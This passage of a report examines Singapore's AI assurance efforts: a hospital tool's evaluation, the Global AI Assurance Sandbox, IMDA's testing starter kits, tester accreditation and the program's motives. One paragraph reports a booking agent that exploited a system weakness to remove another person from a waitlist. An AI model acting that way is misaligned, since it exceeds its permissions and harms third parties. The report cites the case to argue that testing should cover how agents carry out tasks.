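SoftServe measured two things separately: whether the tool extracted eight key facts correctly, and whether it made the right recommendation. The test data were about 100 anonymized past reports, for which hospital staff and medical experts had prepared the correct answers. SoftServe put those answers and the tool's output into the same format and planned five tests:

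- Test A compared the tool's eight facts with the correct ones.
- Test B compared its recommendation with the correct one.
- Test C looked for contradictions among the tool's facts, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a kind of polyp) in a patient who had none.
- Test D checked the recommendation against the guidelines, which SoftServe had turned into computer code.
- Test E would have looked for contradictions in the experts' answers, but the team did not run it during the pilot.

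Ordinary scripts made the comparisons, so SoftServe did not need a second language model as a judge. The project took the two teams about 30 hours.

The scores are confidential, but the partners published some findings. Sometimes the tool made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, perhaps because several facts can point to the same advice. For example, if one large polyp is enough to call for an early repeat examination, miscounting the small ones would not change the recommendation. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these errors, which could lead to bad advice for another patient.

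The partners also reported that extracting one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. This evidence is weaker because the facts extracted one at a time were those in the answer key. SoftServe's code also left out some unusual cases, so a few of the apparent mistakes may have come from the test rather than the tool.

A hundred reports is a small sample for testing a medical tool. Even if the tool had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could have been as high as 3 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases because they had spent much of their time deciding what to test.

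It is easy to underestimate how many cases a rare failure requires. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that happens 0.01 percent of the time with 99.99 percent confidence. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in n prompts is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>n</sup>

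With 10,000 prompts, that is only about 63 percent. Reaching 99.99 percent would take about 92,000.

### The sandbox and the starter kits

The pilot led to a continuing program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025. The sandbox is mainly an introduction service and does not provide a software environment. The AI Verify Foundation assesses applicants and introduces them to possible partners, and the two sides then negotiate the terms. They have three months to finish the testing and write a case study for publication, according to the foundation's current web page, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*.

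The foundation charges nothing for its help, but the tester may charge the company whose application it tests. In its slides from the program's first year, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation said it was working toward paying part of these fees, with testing in Singapore as one condition. The company still chooses its tester, which creates the usual conflict of interest. Regulators may observe, but participants can keep them out. Nobody certifies the application afterward.

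By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot, which had 17 case studies, since the foundation presented 13 new ones that month. The new applications included a hiring agent and a chatbot that gives children early emotional support. Changi General Hospital returned to test a different application, a chatbot that helps junior doctors look up treatment guidelines, which is a small sign that it found the first test worthwhile.

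IMDA turned the pilot's lessons into voluntary guidance. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), released in January, covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious prompts. A company first decides which risks matter and what results would be good enough. It then tests the application's answers, examines individual components such as filters where necessary, and decides whether the application is ready.

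IMDA does not set a universal baseline, because a diagnostic tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot that answers customers' questions. That is sensible, but it means a company can set itself a low threshold and meet it, as under the White House accord. IMDA is developing some shared benchmarks for local needs, including tests of Singaporean law and of content that would be harmful or illegal in Singapore.

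A second kit, released on 14 October 2026, covers AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports an example given by IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong. An agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the agent got its user a place could count this as a success, so the kit also covers how an agent carries out its task, including which tools and information it uses and whether it stays within its permissions.

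### Accredited testers

On the same day, the foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five are also listed among the pilot's testers. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), so a firm accredited to test chatbots for false answers might not be accredited to test them for bias.

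Singapore accredits assurance firms using its own guidance, while Britain put off accreditation partly because there were few standards to assess firms against. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* explains that the foundation checks a firm's technical claims against guidelines such as the starter kit. The foundation also examines the firm's finances, capacity and track record, expects a commitment to do business in Singapore, and charges no fees.

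Unlike OSHA's rules for electrical laboratories, the listed criteria do not require testers to be independent of their clients. They would not clearly stop a firm from testing a chatbot it had helped design. The foundation warns buyers that a tester's accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system.

Better criteria may come from an international standard that Singapore has proposed, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The pilot's testers had asked for this, partly in the hope that two testers would reach the same result on the same system. The pilot provided little evidence on whether they would. Two applications had two testers each,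 but the testers seem to have done different jobs.

### Why test applications

The American federal center and evaluators such as METR mostly test frontier models or examine the companies that develop them. Singapore does some of this through its AI Safety Institute, but the sandbox accepts only applications built on models. The foundation gives two reasons for this in its pilot report. First, the acceptable error rate depends on where an application is used, and a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office help desk. Second, an application connects a model to databases, instructions and other software, any of which can fail.

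A high score on a general medical benchmark would not have shown whether Changi General Hospital's tool could count polyps in the hospital's own reports. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* similarly describes standard benchmarks as a possible starting point that rarely covers everything that matters in real use.

But testing applications leaves out other dangers. SoftServe had no reason to ask whether the model inside the hospital's tool could help someone make a biological weapon. If that model had a flaw, every company using it might have to discover it separately, whereas one good test of the model could reveal it to them all. A hospital would benefit from tests of both the application and the model.

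Testing applications also suits a voluntary program, because a company has more reason to pay for tests of faults that would hurt its own business than for studies of harm to third parties.

### Singapore's reasons

IMDA and the foundation believe generative AI could greatly benefit the economy, but only if hospitals, banks and government agencies trust it enough to use it widely. Ng said the October measures aimed to help organizations "adopt AI with greater confidence". On this view, testing is meant to speed up adoption, so a program that made AI harder to use would defeat its purpose.

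Shared tools and introductions are also meant to help with practical problems. Technical testers are scarce, and businesses have no clear definition of a qualified one, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Small companies may be unable to afford testing software or may not know what to ask for. A free toolkit lowers the cost, and an introduction to a tester saves a buyer such as a hospital from searching through unfamiliar firms.

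Singapore also hopes to gain influence and business. The foundation sees the shortage of technical testers as an opportunity for the country to help set testing standards. Chee reports that the new tools are meant to give Singapore a global reputation as a testbed for AI safety. The local conditions on funding and accreditation fit this aim because they encourage foreign testing firms to bring work to Singapore.

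### Private results and influential members

The sandbox's participants are unlikely to be typical. A company that volunteers for outside testing is probably more careful than one that doesn't, and the foundation prefers applications it can learn something new from. The public can learn from the case studies how testers worked, but usually not whether an application did well, because the scores stay private. A patient at Changi General Hospital, for example, can't find out how often the hospital's tool made mistakes.

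A hospital might not have joined if it had to publish every failure, and other testers would then have learned nothing from its experience. But the foundation, like the American testing center, could publish totals for the serious problems found and fixed without naming anyone. Without such numbers, it is hard to tell whether the program has made AI in Singapore safer or has mainly helped testers find customers.

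The foundation's membership raises the same concern as developers' role in NIST's consortium. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce sell AI products and, as premier members, help decide which tests the foundation develops. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also advised on the kit for agents, and in June 2026 IMDA formed a partnership with Microsoft on frontier AI safety, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). Testing firms also have a stake, and Advai, which tested an application in the pilot, is a general member of the foundation.

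Several features of the design limit this influence. IMDA owns the foundation, anyone can inspect or extend the open-source tools, and AI Verify has no pass mark for a company to lower. The sandbox tests only applications, which spares the largest members direct tests of their models. That may suit them, but the case for testing applications is strong enough to explain the rule without a hidden motive. It would be harder for outsiders to notice if the premier members decided not to build a useful test. Publishing the proposals they reject, with reasons, would make such decisions easier to spot.
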